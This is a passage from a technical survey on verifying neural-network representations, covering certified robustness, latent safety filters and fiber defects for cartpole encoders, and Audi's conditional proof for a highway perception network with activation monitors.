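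The reply works best where something other than the classifier under test can determine the correct label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses a reference classifier to end the ball where the meaning of the input changes. On synthetic graphs, all the networks it tests are "over-robust" for many nodes, meaning their predictions stay constant beyond that point. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) notes that removing one key tile can make a video game level unsolvable, so a good classifier of solvable levels should respond to that change. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, provide a logic that can directly state the repaired requirement that the region where the label stays constant must lie inside the region where a given condition is true. For photographs, that condition still needs a formal definition.

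In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), Niazi, Anani and colleagues instead estimate a suitable region from data. They build on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the most common label, and uses a statistical test to find how much the image can change without altering that label. Standard smoothing adds equal noise in all directions, whereas Niazi and colleagues shape the noise according to how the 500 most similar training images vary. When detecting smiles in portraits at a high noise setting, their method had a certified accuracy of 86%, compared with 45% for standard smoothing, which answered "No-Smile" every time.

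But the variations in their certified regions include altered smiles and open or closed mouths. The method selects similar images without regard to their labels, so a region can include both smiling and non-smiling faces. A high score could therefore partly reflect a classifier that ignores smiles. The certificate also uses the original image's noise shape for every altered version, but a deployed system that receives only an altered version would have to estimate a new shape from that version's neighbours.

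### Certified training and invariance since 2025

Certified training, which optimises a network for provable robustness, still rewards a constant label across the whole ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the leading methods and compared them:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
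| MNIST | 0.3 | 98–99% | 93–94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 69–82% | 56–65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51–56% | 34–35% |

They find progress at the larger radii has stalled, and suggest that MNIST has probably reached a performance barrier. The human study is a reason to doubt that a higher MNIST score would be desirable. If 21% of digits can be turned into another digit at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a classifier that agrees with people can have a certified accuracy of at most 79%. At a score of 94%, at least 15% of test digits would then have a certificate that covers an image people read differently. This estimate comes from only 100 altered images, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

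The extreme case, a network that passes every robustness test because it ignores its input, also occurs in practice. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that certified training on text sometimes produced classifiers that gave every document the same label, so their certified accuracy equalled their ordinary accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed can change certified robustness by more than most published improvements. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more than certificates provide.

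Other recent evidence complicates the idea that more robust networks are always more invariant. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, this set had an effective dimension of about 3,060, and samples from it looked like noise. Natural images of one class have an effective dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions. For a few classes in the most robust networks, the samples resembled the right animal.

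Both findings can be true because Tramèr and colleagues tested small regions around real images, where robustness training forces the label to stay constant, whereas Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole input space, most of which is far from any real image. Part of the shrinkage may also come from the 90% threshold, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on test images they classify correctly.

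Robust networks also seem to ignore similar changes to an image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) maps the changes that leave a network's response intact. It found that when an image was altered in this way for one robust network, other networks with the same type of robustness still recognised its original class. Agreement between two robust networks is therefore weak evidence that either has kept the information a task needs, because both may have lost the same part of it.

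## Cartpole encoders and safety certificates

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a robot's controller acts many times a second, and each action changes what the sensor records next. Information that is irrelevant now may matter a few seconds later. A sequence of representations may also contain information that no single representation does. A safety proof for a robot must therefore cover the motion of the physical system as well as the encoder.

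### Barrier functions

Let $x$ be the physical state of a robot, such as its position and speed, and $u$ the control input. Let $h(x)$ be a safety function, which is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call the system safe if it never leaves the set $h \ge 0$ after starting inside it. In the simplest version, it is enough that

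$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches 0, the permitted rate of fall also shrinks to 0, so $h$ cannot become negative.

If every state has an input that satisfies the inequality, $h$ is a control barrier function. A safety filter checks each of the controller's inputs and replaces any that violates the inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it. For example, if a cart at position $x$ moves with speed $u$ and must not pass the point 1, we can set $h = 1 - x$, and the inequality becomes $u \le \alpha(1-x)$. For $\alpha = 1$, a cart at 0.5 may move toward that point at a speed of at most 0.5, so the filter reduces a speed of 2 to 0.5.

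### Moving the filter into the representation

This method requires a formula for $h$, and nobody can write one for whether an open bag of sweets is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore run the safety calculation on the output of a world model. A world model encodes observations into a representation $z$, often called a latent state, and predicts how $z$ will change after each action. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give negative values to failures. A second network then approximates

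$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the predicted next representation after action $a$. $V(z)$ is negative if the robot has already failed or if every course of action leads to failure. When $V$ falls to the border, this latent safety filter overrides the controller with the action that has the highest value. The filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that imitated demonstrations. It also kept a robot arm from spilling a bag of Skittles under human remote control.

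Abrupt switching can stop a robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) replaced the switching with smooth corrections from a barrier function on $z$ and doubled the task-completion rate.

Both filters depend entirely on $z$, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that any assurance applies only within the robot's representation of the world. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed such filters failing on real hardware in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* Mootz, Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) then asked, in *Latent Safety Filters*, when a safety proof about a lossy representation also holds for the physical system. Their $E$ acts directly on the physical state $x$, so its fibers consist of physical states.

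### What an accurate latent model guarantees

An earlier answer concentrated on the accuracy of the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define $\gamma$ as the largest difference, over all relevant states, between the true rate of change of $z$ and the model's prediction. Suppose a function $\varphi(z)$ satisfies the barrier inequality for the latent model and changes by at most $L$ per unit of $z$. The model error can make $\varphi$ fall faster by at most $L\gamma$, so on the real system

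$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\varphi(E(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,\varphi(E(x)) - L\gamma.$$

Once $\varphi$ has dropped to $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is 0 and $\varphi$ can fall no further.

This bounds $\varphi$ from below but does not yet guarantee physical safety. To guarantee it, Lutkus and colleagues require that the encoder map no unsafe state to a representation where $\varphi \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$. A single unsafe state therefore excludes its whole fiber (all the states with the same representation), and if every fiber contains an unsafe state, the theorem certifies nothing.

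In one of their examples, a vehicle must stay at least 4.5 units away from another that drives at constant velocity. The encoder reduces six numbers to three, namely the vehicles' relative position (two numbers) and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 gives $\gamma = 1$, and with $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ the extra margin is 0.5. A barrier designed for a distance of 5 therefore guarantees 4.5. The example works because the researchers chose an encoder that keeps the distance exactly, so all states in a fiber are equally safe. They also trained an encoder for balancing a pole, but they estimated its constants on a grid of points and say this is not a rigorous verification.

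### A hidden coordinate that defeats every certificate

Mootz and colleagues show what can happen without that condition. Their example has two coordinates,

$$\dot x_1 = u, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - a x_2,$$

with encoder $E(x) = x_1$ and true safety $h(x) = 1 - x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. A certificate is a function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(E(x)) \le h(x)$ for every state the system can reach, so that a nonnegative $\varphi$ implies a safe state.

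Suppose $a = -1$, which makes $x_2$ unstable, and the controller always chooses $u = 0$. Two runs both start with $x_1 = 0$, but one starts with $x_2 = 0$ and the other with $x_2 = 0.01$. In the first run, nothing moves and $h$ stays at 1. In the second, $x_2 = 0.01e^t$, so $h = 1 - 0.005e^t$, which becomes negative after about 5.3 units of time and keeps falling without limit.

In both runs the representation and the input are 0 at all times. The latent model $\dot z = u$ is exact, so $\gamma = 0$. The function $1 - z$ satisfies the barrier inequality and stays at 1, so a filter that uses it always classifies the system as safe. No other function $\varphi(z)$ would do better, because $\varphi(0)$ would have to lie below every value of $h$ in the second run, where $h$ is unbounded below.

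A separate monitor cannot detect the failure either. Any program given only past representations and inputs receives identical data from the two runs, so it must return the same output for both. In the five-cell corridor described earlier, memory made up for a poor distance sensor, but here the two histories are identical, so memory cannot help and the system needs a different encoder or another sensor.

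The impossibility depends on three conditions holding together:

- the hidden direction never affects the representation;
- it is unstable, so small differences grow;
- true safety has no lower bound along the reachable part of the fiber.

If $x_2$ does affect the representation, through $\dot x_1 = u + c x_2$, the controller can compute $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$, but with $c = 0.01$ an error of 0.01 in $\dot z$ becomes an error of 1 in $x_2$. If $x_2$ is stable instead ($a > 0$), it stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does, so $h$ has a lower bound.

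Removing unboundedness restores a certificate even though $x_2$ remains hidden and unstable. Replace $x_2$ in the safety function with $\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 1. Then

$$h(x) = 1 - x_1 - \tfrac12\tanh(x_2) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - x_1,$$

so $\varphi(z) = \tfrac12 - z$ is a certificate. The price is caution: the filter must keep $z$ at or below 0.5, although a state with $x_2 = 0$ is safe all the way to 1.

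A robot in a finite room usually has a safety function with a lower bound, so the third condition will rarely hold literally. But a certificate can exist and still be useless. If the factor $\tfrac12$ in this example were 2, the best certificate would be $-1 - z$, which is already negative at $z = 0$. For a real robot, how far the safety function can fall matters more than whether the fall is finite.

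### The fiber defect

The fiber defect measures that fall. Choose a reachable reference state $x_z$ in each fiber, and define

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the reachable states with representation $z$. The defect is the largest drop in true safety below the reference state among states the filter cannot tell apart. Suppose the designer has calibrated the barrier so that $\varphi(z) \le h(x_z)$. For every reachable state in the fiber,

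$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_z) - D(z) \;\ge\; \varphi(z) - D(z).$$

True safety is therefore at least the barrier value minus the defect. If $\bar D$ is the largest defect over all reachable fibers, combining this with the limit on $\varphi$ gives

$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\Big)$$

at all times, provided $\varphi$ starts at or above $-L\gamma/\alpha$. The right-hand side is negative or zero, so this only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee $h \ge 0$, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the shifted barrier still satisfies its inequality.

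Mootz and colleagues work through the two-coordinate example with $x_1$ held at 0.5 and $x_2$ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier $1 - z$ and the true safety of the reference state $(0.5, 0)$ both equal 0.5. With $a = 0.8$, $x_2$ drifts towards $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and never exceeds 0.8. The defect is $\tfrac12 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so true safety is at least $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. This bound is tight because the true safety of the state $(0.5, 0.8)$ is exactly 0.1.

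Applying their formula to other values of $a$ shows how the defect grows as the hidden coordinate becomes less stable:

| $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Barrier value | Defect | Lower bound on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or below | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The latent model is exact in every row, so neither its error nor the barrier value gives any warning.

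If the separation property held with $h$ as the task variable, safety would vary by less than $\delta$ within a fiber, so $D(z) \le \delta$. Bounding the defect is a weaker requirement than separation, because the defect excludes unreachable states and states safer than the reference.

Other methods account for this ambiguity during verification. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use a latent model that returns a set containing every possible next representation for all the states that share the current one. They reduced a simulated robot's 26-dimensional state, which included 24 range readings, to two dimensions. They verified that the robot would reach its goal and avoid obstacles from about 48% of the latent space. The result holds for the original system with at least 99.99% confidence, given assumptions about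 the smoothness of the dynamics and the learned model. However, the method needs an encoder with a special convex structure, so it does not apply to most existing encoders.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, also replace a single point with a set, but their set represents uncertainty about the current state. In 4.1% of evaluations on a simulated drone with a hanging load, the point-based check reported safety but the set-based check did not. Better sensors would reduce uncertainty about the state but not the size of a fiber, because the encoder determines the fiber.

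### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, a short calculation shows whether the defect is finite. Let $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, $z = Cx$ and $h(x) = w^\top x + \text{constant}$. A direction $d$ is hidden if $Cd$, $CAd$, $CA^2d$ and so on are all zero, because moving the state along $d$ then changes neither the current representation nor any later one. Any controller that sees only representations therefore gives the same inputs to two states that differ by a hidden $d$. These inputs cancel in the difference between the two states, which follows $\dot d = Ad$.

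*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a system is detectable if every hidden mode is stable. A weaker condition is enough for safety. Mootz and colleagues call $h$ safety-detectable if $w^\top d = 0$ for every hidden direction $d$ that grows, so the encoder may discard an unstable direction that has no effect on safety. *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (2023) describes the equivalent condition in estimation theory, functional detectability, which requires every mode to be stable, observable or orthogonal to the function of interest.

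In the two-coordinate example, the $x_2$-axis is hidden and $w = (-1, -\tfrac12)$. When $a < 0$, the hidden direction grows and $w$ is not orthogonal to it, so the test fails. The test passes if $h$ depends on $x_1$ alone.

If the test passes, the defect is finite, and every calibrated barrier gives a lower bound on true safety. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists. Both results require a bounded starting set, a bounded observable part of the state, and no hidden mode exactly on the border between growth and decay. The negative result also requires that the starting set contain a small ball around a state from which $h$ stays bounded above. Engineers can run the test before they train a controller or a barrier. But passing does not show that the defect is small, and the row with $a = 0.1$ passes with a defect of 2.5.

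Ordinary training does not ensure that an encoder passes. Toso and colleagues studied world models that learn to predict their own next representation, with a penalty that stops the encoder from giving every input the same output. They proved that such training can reach its lowest loss while the encoder discards every unstable direction. In simulation, they trained encoders on images and motion measurements of a cartpole, a cart on a track with a hinged pole that a controller must keep upright. A controller designed from a linear approximation of the latent model failed in all ten trials. When training included an added term that reconstructs the actions from the first and last representations, the controller succeeded in all ten.

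However, two planners that searched through predicted action sequences balanced the pole in at least nine of ten trials with the original encoders. Those encoders had therefore kept enough information for the task, but the linear controller could not use it.

### An encoder that sees only the pole

Mootz and colleagues also used a simulated cartpole, but their safety condition depends on the cart's position, $p$, measured in metres from the centre of the track. The track extends 2 metres to either side, so the safety value $h = 1 - |p|/2$ is 1 at the centre and 0 at either end.

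The first encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on those two values and the applied force, but not on the cart's position or velocity. A controller that sees only the pole can therefore balance it, and the latent model can be perfect, even though the encoding contains no information about the only quantity that matters for safety.

In two simulated runs, the pole started 0.1 radians from upright. The first cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the second started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The two runs had identical representations and inputs throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

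The linear test does not cover this case because a coasting cart's position grows steadily rather than exponentially. Still, no certificate exists, because if the pole is upright and the cart is already moving, the representation and the input stay at 0 while the cart coasts away without limit.

### Thirty pairs of learned encoders

The main experiment tested whether the fiber defect identifies a bad encoder when the latent-model error does not. Mootz and colleagues trained small networks that take the four numbers describing the cartpole, pass them through 16 hidden neurons and output two numbers. One version learned to predict how its outputs would change over time and to imitate an expert controller. The other was also trained with a safety-readout loss, which penalized it when a linear formula could not recover the cart's position from the two outputs. They trained 30 encoders of each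 version on the same 40 runs, with matching random seeds.

The two versions imitated the expert equally well, but the estimated defects did not overlap at all:

| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders that kept the cart on the track | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average error in recovering cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Latent-model error, mean (range) | 0.96 (0.23–2.27) | 1.29 (0.38–3.49) |
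| Median estimated defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Non-vacuous bounds | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Since safety falls by 0.5 per metre, a defect of 0.803 means the cart's distance from the centre can vary by about 1.6 metres while the representation stays the same. With the readout loss, it can vary by about 6 centimetres. The latent-model error was, if anything, slightly higher for the better encoders, so choosing the encoder with the most accurate latent model would not have helped.

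A bound is non-vacuous here if the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the model-error margin and the defect, so that the bound could certify at least some positions. Whether a bound is non-vacuous depends partly on the rate $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 4, because the model-error margin is $L\gamma/\alpha$ and grows as $\alpha$ falls. With $\alpha$ at 1, 2, 4 and 8, the readout encoders had 3, 19, 29 and 30 non-vacuous bounds out of 30. The plain encoders had none at any of these rates, because changing $\alpha$ does not reduce the defect.

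Almost all the plain encoders kept the cart safe in the tests, so the split shows what a proof could cover, not which carts crashed. For the one exception, Mootz and colleagues calibrated the barrier on the four runs in which the cart stayed on the track. In the fifth run, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier still read 0.26.

None of these encoders has a safety certificate. The researchers estimated the defects from recorded states, partly by comparing states with nearly equal representations and partly by searching along fibers for lower values of $h$. Either method can overestimate or underestimate the true defect. The researchers also did not build a safety filter. The encoders received the exact physical state, not images, and learned from an expert that also had access to the full state.

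For networks this small, a verifier might supply the missing proof using the earlier one-copy argument. If it proved that the linear formula recovers the cart's position to within $\eta$ metres throughout a region containing all reachable states, the defect would be at most $\eta$. But the measured 0.6 centimetres is an average, and the worst case could be much larger.

### From exact states to camera images

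The defect is hard to use with images because computing it requires the true state and a numerical safety function, while robot recordings often contain only safe or unsafe labels. With these labels, the defect is 1 whenever a fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, so it doesn't distinguish the better of two flawed encoders. Recordings also rarely contain two states from the same fiber, which would also be a problem for the audit of recorded states if it used camera images.

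A follow-up by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, instead groups similar representations and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe action.

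They tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that appears only in the camera image. The filters used three representations: the planner's own, one from the same kind of model with safety labels added to its training, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold on held-out data so that the chance of accepting a new unsafe action was at most 2%. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, and the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other.

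| Representation | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Unsafe actions accepted (block only) | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| With safety labels added | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's encoder received images of the block but almost completely erased it. The representations of the two scenes in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than those of unrelated scenes, which makes them near-collisions for a two-copy query with any realistic $\varepsilon$. All three filters still accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended. However, the planner's filter accepted 15.3% of the actions that the block made unsafe. The overall rate didn't reveal this because most unsafe actions involved walls.

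Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, although a similar addition had worked well for the cartpole. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6% of runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many cells for the representations, it fell to 0.37 for the separate encoder and about 0.85 for the planner's own encoder. The 2% limit is a statistical guarantee for the random actions in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to actions a planner chooses.

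## A highway perception network at Audi

Researchers can look up the true state in a simulator, but a camera on a real road supplies only images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied a network that Audi had developed as a standby system for automated driving. The network read road images and output the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. The researchers wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left".

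The network was hard to verify because nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels, and because the network was too large for the verifiers of the time. Verifying over all possible pixel values didn't help, because the search always returned counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture.

### Learning to recognise a right bend

Cheng and colleagues cut the network at a layer close to the output. Let $E$ be everything up to that layer and $H$ the few layers after it, so that the whole network computes $H(E(x))$. People label training images according to whether the road bends right. A small second network $c$, called the property characterizer, then learns to predict the label from the representation $E(x)$. It must match every training label, and the researchers assume it is also correct on every other image.

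This assumption is itself a claim about retained information. If $c(E(x)) = 1$ exactly when the road bends right, then no image of a right bend shares a representation with an image of any other road, so there are no collisions for this property. The study assumes this, and its proof concerns whether the late layers then use the information safely.

### The proof and its monitor

The verifier searches for a representation $z$ that satisfies three conditions:

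$$z \in S, \qquad c(z) = 1, \qquad H(z) \in R,$$

where $R$ is the set of forbidden outputs, such as "far left", and $S$ is a set of representations to consider. Pixels no longer appear. The remaining layers use ReLUs and batch normalisation (a fixed linear rescaling once training is over), so a mixed-integer encoding describes them exactly.

If $S$ contains every representation that any image could produce, an UNSAT answer proves the property for all images, provided the characterizer is correct. But such an $S$ usually also contains many representations that no road image produces, and one of these may violate the property. Cheng and colleagues therefore built $S$ from data recorded on a segment of the A9 highway, in varying weather and lanes. They bounded each neuron by the lowest and highest values it took in this data, which gives a box. The box was often too loose, so in some cases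 they also bounded the differences between neighbouring neurons, which cuts the box down to a smaller polyhedron.

An invented example with two neurons shows why the differences matter. Suppose both neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in the recorded data, and $z_2 - z_1$ always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The characterizer detects a right bend when $z_2 \ge 0.6$. The steering output is $1 - 2z_1$, where positive values mean left and values of at least 0.5 mean far left. The box alone allows $z = (0.1, 0.9)$, which combines a right bend with a far-left steering output of 0.8, so the proof fails. With the limits on the difference, $z_1$ must be at least 0.5 whenever $z_2 \ge 0.6$, so the steering output is at most 0 and the verifier can exclude far left.

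The polyhedron covers the recorded images, but a new image may fall outside it. A runtime monitor checks each new representation against the recorded limits and raises a warning if it breaks one, because the proof no longer applies. The check takes little computation, since it only compares numbers that the network already computes.

However, the monitor covers only one of the two assumptions. It can detect unfamiliar activations, but not information that $E$ has lost. If $E$ gives an image of a bend the same representation as a recorded image of a straight road, that representation lies inside the polyhedron and the monitor raises no warning.

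### When the characterizer misses a bend

A real characterizer makes mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues divide all images into four groups with these probabilities:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | $\gamma$ | $1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |

The images in the $\beta$ group make a proof harder to find, because the verifier has to prove the property for them as well, but they don't weaken the guarantee. The images in the $\gamma$ group do weaken it, because they show right bends that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee therefore holds only with probability $1-\gamma$, and only if the network behaves safely on any right bends in the training data that the characterizer misses.

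That number can greatly overstate how well the guarantee covers right bends, because $\gamma$ is a share of all images, not just those showing a right bend. Suppose 2% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses half of them. Then $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the guarantee holds with 99% probability, yet it covers only half of the bends. At ten images a second, the uncovered 1% amounts to 360 images an hour. If the characterizer always output 0, the search could never satisfy $c(z) = 1$, so every property would count as proved, with a guarantee of 98%. The characterizer's recall, $\alpha/(\alpha+\gamma)$, is more informative because it is the share of right bends that the characterizer recognises.

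Recall can be low for this kind of detector. Feature-Guided Analysis, a later method, fits a decision tree to a network's activations and extracts rules that signal a feature of the image. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the method on new data and list the original results for an object detector used in driving:

| Rule detects | Network and data | Correct when it fires | Share of cases found |
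|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Object detector, driving | 91% | 59% |
| Pedestrian | Object detector, driving | 70% | 35% |
| Digits and groups of digits (average) | Digit classifier, MNIST | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma types and pairs of types (average) | Tissue classifier | 99.4% | 46% |

A proof that relied on the vehicle rule would leave out 41% of the images that contain a vehicle. The figures are for the best rule for each feature, so combining several rules would leave out fewer images. But a rule that is almost never wrong when it applies can still leave most of the relevant images out of a proof.

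### Far left excluded, straight ahead not

Cheng and colleagues report a conditional proof that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect the main reason was the network itself.

The method can also fail in other ways. In the two-neuron example, the point $(0.5, 0.6)$ satisfies all the recorded limits, counts as a right bend and gives a steering output of exactly 0, so the verifier would return it as a counterexample even if no image produced those activations. The study reports no road image on which the network steered straight into a bend. The property may also be poorly worded. When a bend is very slight, the correct waypoint is almost straight ahead, so the property needs a gap between the bends it covers and the steering it forbids, much like the $\delta$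 in the separation property.

The property that failed is the more informative one. A network that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would pass the first test, because it would never steer far left, but it would fail the second. The conditional proof therefore rules out one gross error but doesn't show that information about the bend affects the waypoint at all.

### Had the late layers dropped the traffic?

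The researchers did not reach the proof stage for some properties. For example, a characterizer trained to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the information bottleneck, the theory that a network that turns large inputs into a few outputs discards information unrelated to those outputs, leaving little of it in the late layers.

As a general theory, this has not held up well. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which hidden layers lost information during training if they used an activation function that flattens out at both ends, but not if they used ReLUs. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computed mutual information exactly, instead of estimating it, for networks with rounded activations. It also found no such compression in ReLU layers, and larger networks lost no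 information at all. Audi's late layers used ReLUs. The dispute isn't quite settled. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes another study that did find compression with ReLUs when the input contained information irrelevant to the task.

Later work on networks that predict continuous quantities supports the explanation better. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on simulated driving images to predict speed and steering angle. By the end of training, the last-layer representations lay almost entirely in a plane, with one dimension for each target. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in several late layers, including in a driving network. A characterizer attached to such a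 layer could extract little except speed and steering angle. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) adds that collapsed representations can even have too few degrees of freedom to reconstruct the targets.

So the explanation is plausible, but none of this work examined Audi's network. Andriopoulos and colleagues saw the collapse only when training used weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The collapse is also only approximate, so a faint trace of a neighbouring car could survive outside the plane, where a suitable classifier might still find it. Not every steering network ignores traffic. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) report in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* that NVIDIA's PilotNet, which outputs steering angles, learned other cars as features.

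The coin-flip result may also have arisen because the classifier was too small, or because it had too few examples or inconsistent labels. Cheng and colleagues report no control experiments that would rule these out. The obvious control is to train the same classifier on the image itself or on an early layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which looks for human chess concepts inside a game-playing network, compares its probes with probes on the raw input. If the classifier also fails on the image or early layer, the late layers don't explain the failure. If it succeeds on an early layer and fails on a late one, the information has disappeared or become harder to extract.

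A more direct test would not use a classifier. It would take pairs of images that differ only in whether the next lane is occupied and measure how far apart their late-layer representations are, as Mootz and colleagues did with the block in their maze. A pair with nearly identical representations would be a near-collision, and this result would not depend on the choice of classifier.

If the late layers had dropped the traffic, whether that was a fault would depend on what the waypoint is used for. If it only has to keep the car in its lane, a vehicle in the next lane often doesn't change the correct waypoint, and a decision-sufficient encoder may discard it. If the waypoint can also lead into the next lane, the loss is dangerous, because a network whose late layers give the same representation whether or not that lane is occupied will output the same waypoint in both cases. For any image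 where that waypoint leads into an empty lane, adding a vehicle there gives a counterexample. Cheng and colleagues also expected that more data or adversarial changes to images would produce counterexamples.

In either case, the verifier cannot use a condition about traffic, because the representation lacks the information needed to express it. Attaching the characterizer to an earlier layer might recover the information, but the proof would then have to cover more layers.

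### Learned properties and monitors since 2019

This early study presented its results as initial. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, so network size alone is less of an obstacle. Road scenes are still difficult to describe formally, and several groups have continued to use learned properties to do so.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on late layers. Their "specification network" reads the image itself and should be trained on different data, so it can recognise a stop sign even if the network under test has discarded it. The verifier then checks that the network under test brakes whenever the specification network detects the sign. This requires the verifier to handle both networks from the pixels onward. In their experiments, the traffic-sign networks had three hidden layers of 12 neurons and read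 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier proved that they gave the right class whenever the specification network detected it, which the researchers attributed to the low resolution. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. As with $\gamma$, the proof does not cover signs that the specification network misses.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, stayed closer to the Audi method. They took their concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and used a learned linear map to translate a classifier's representations into CLIP's. An engineer can then check whether the classifier, whenever it predicts "truck", represents "wheels" more strongly than "ears". As in the Audi study, they verified only the part of the network after the representation,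 here a single linear layer, and only inside boxes around recorded activations. Each query took seconds, but the properties held only in small regions, and some of the boxes that showed no violations contained just one point. The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the translation into CLIP's concepts, which was imperfect. For one image of a plane that the classifier mistook for a ship, the translated representation was also classified as "ship", although CLIP itself recognised the plane.

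Activation monitors have developed separately. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, explain that the box monitor was developed because the Audi proof needed it, and that another group had the same idea around the same time. A single box can include large empty areas between clusters of activations, so later versions use one box per cluster. Others allow a few out-of-range neurons before raising a warning, or record only which neurons are on or off.

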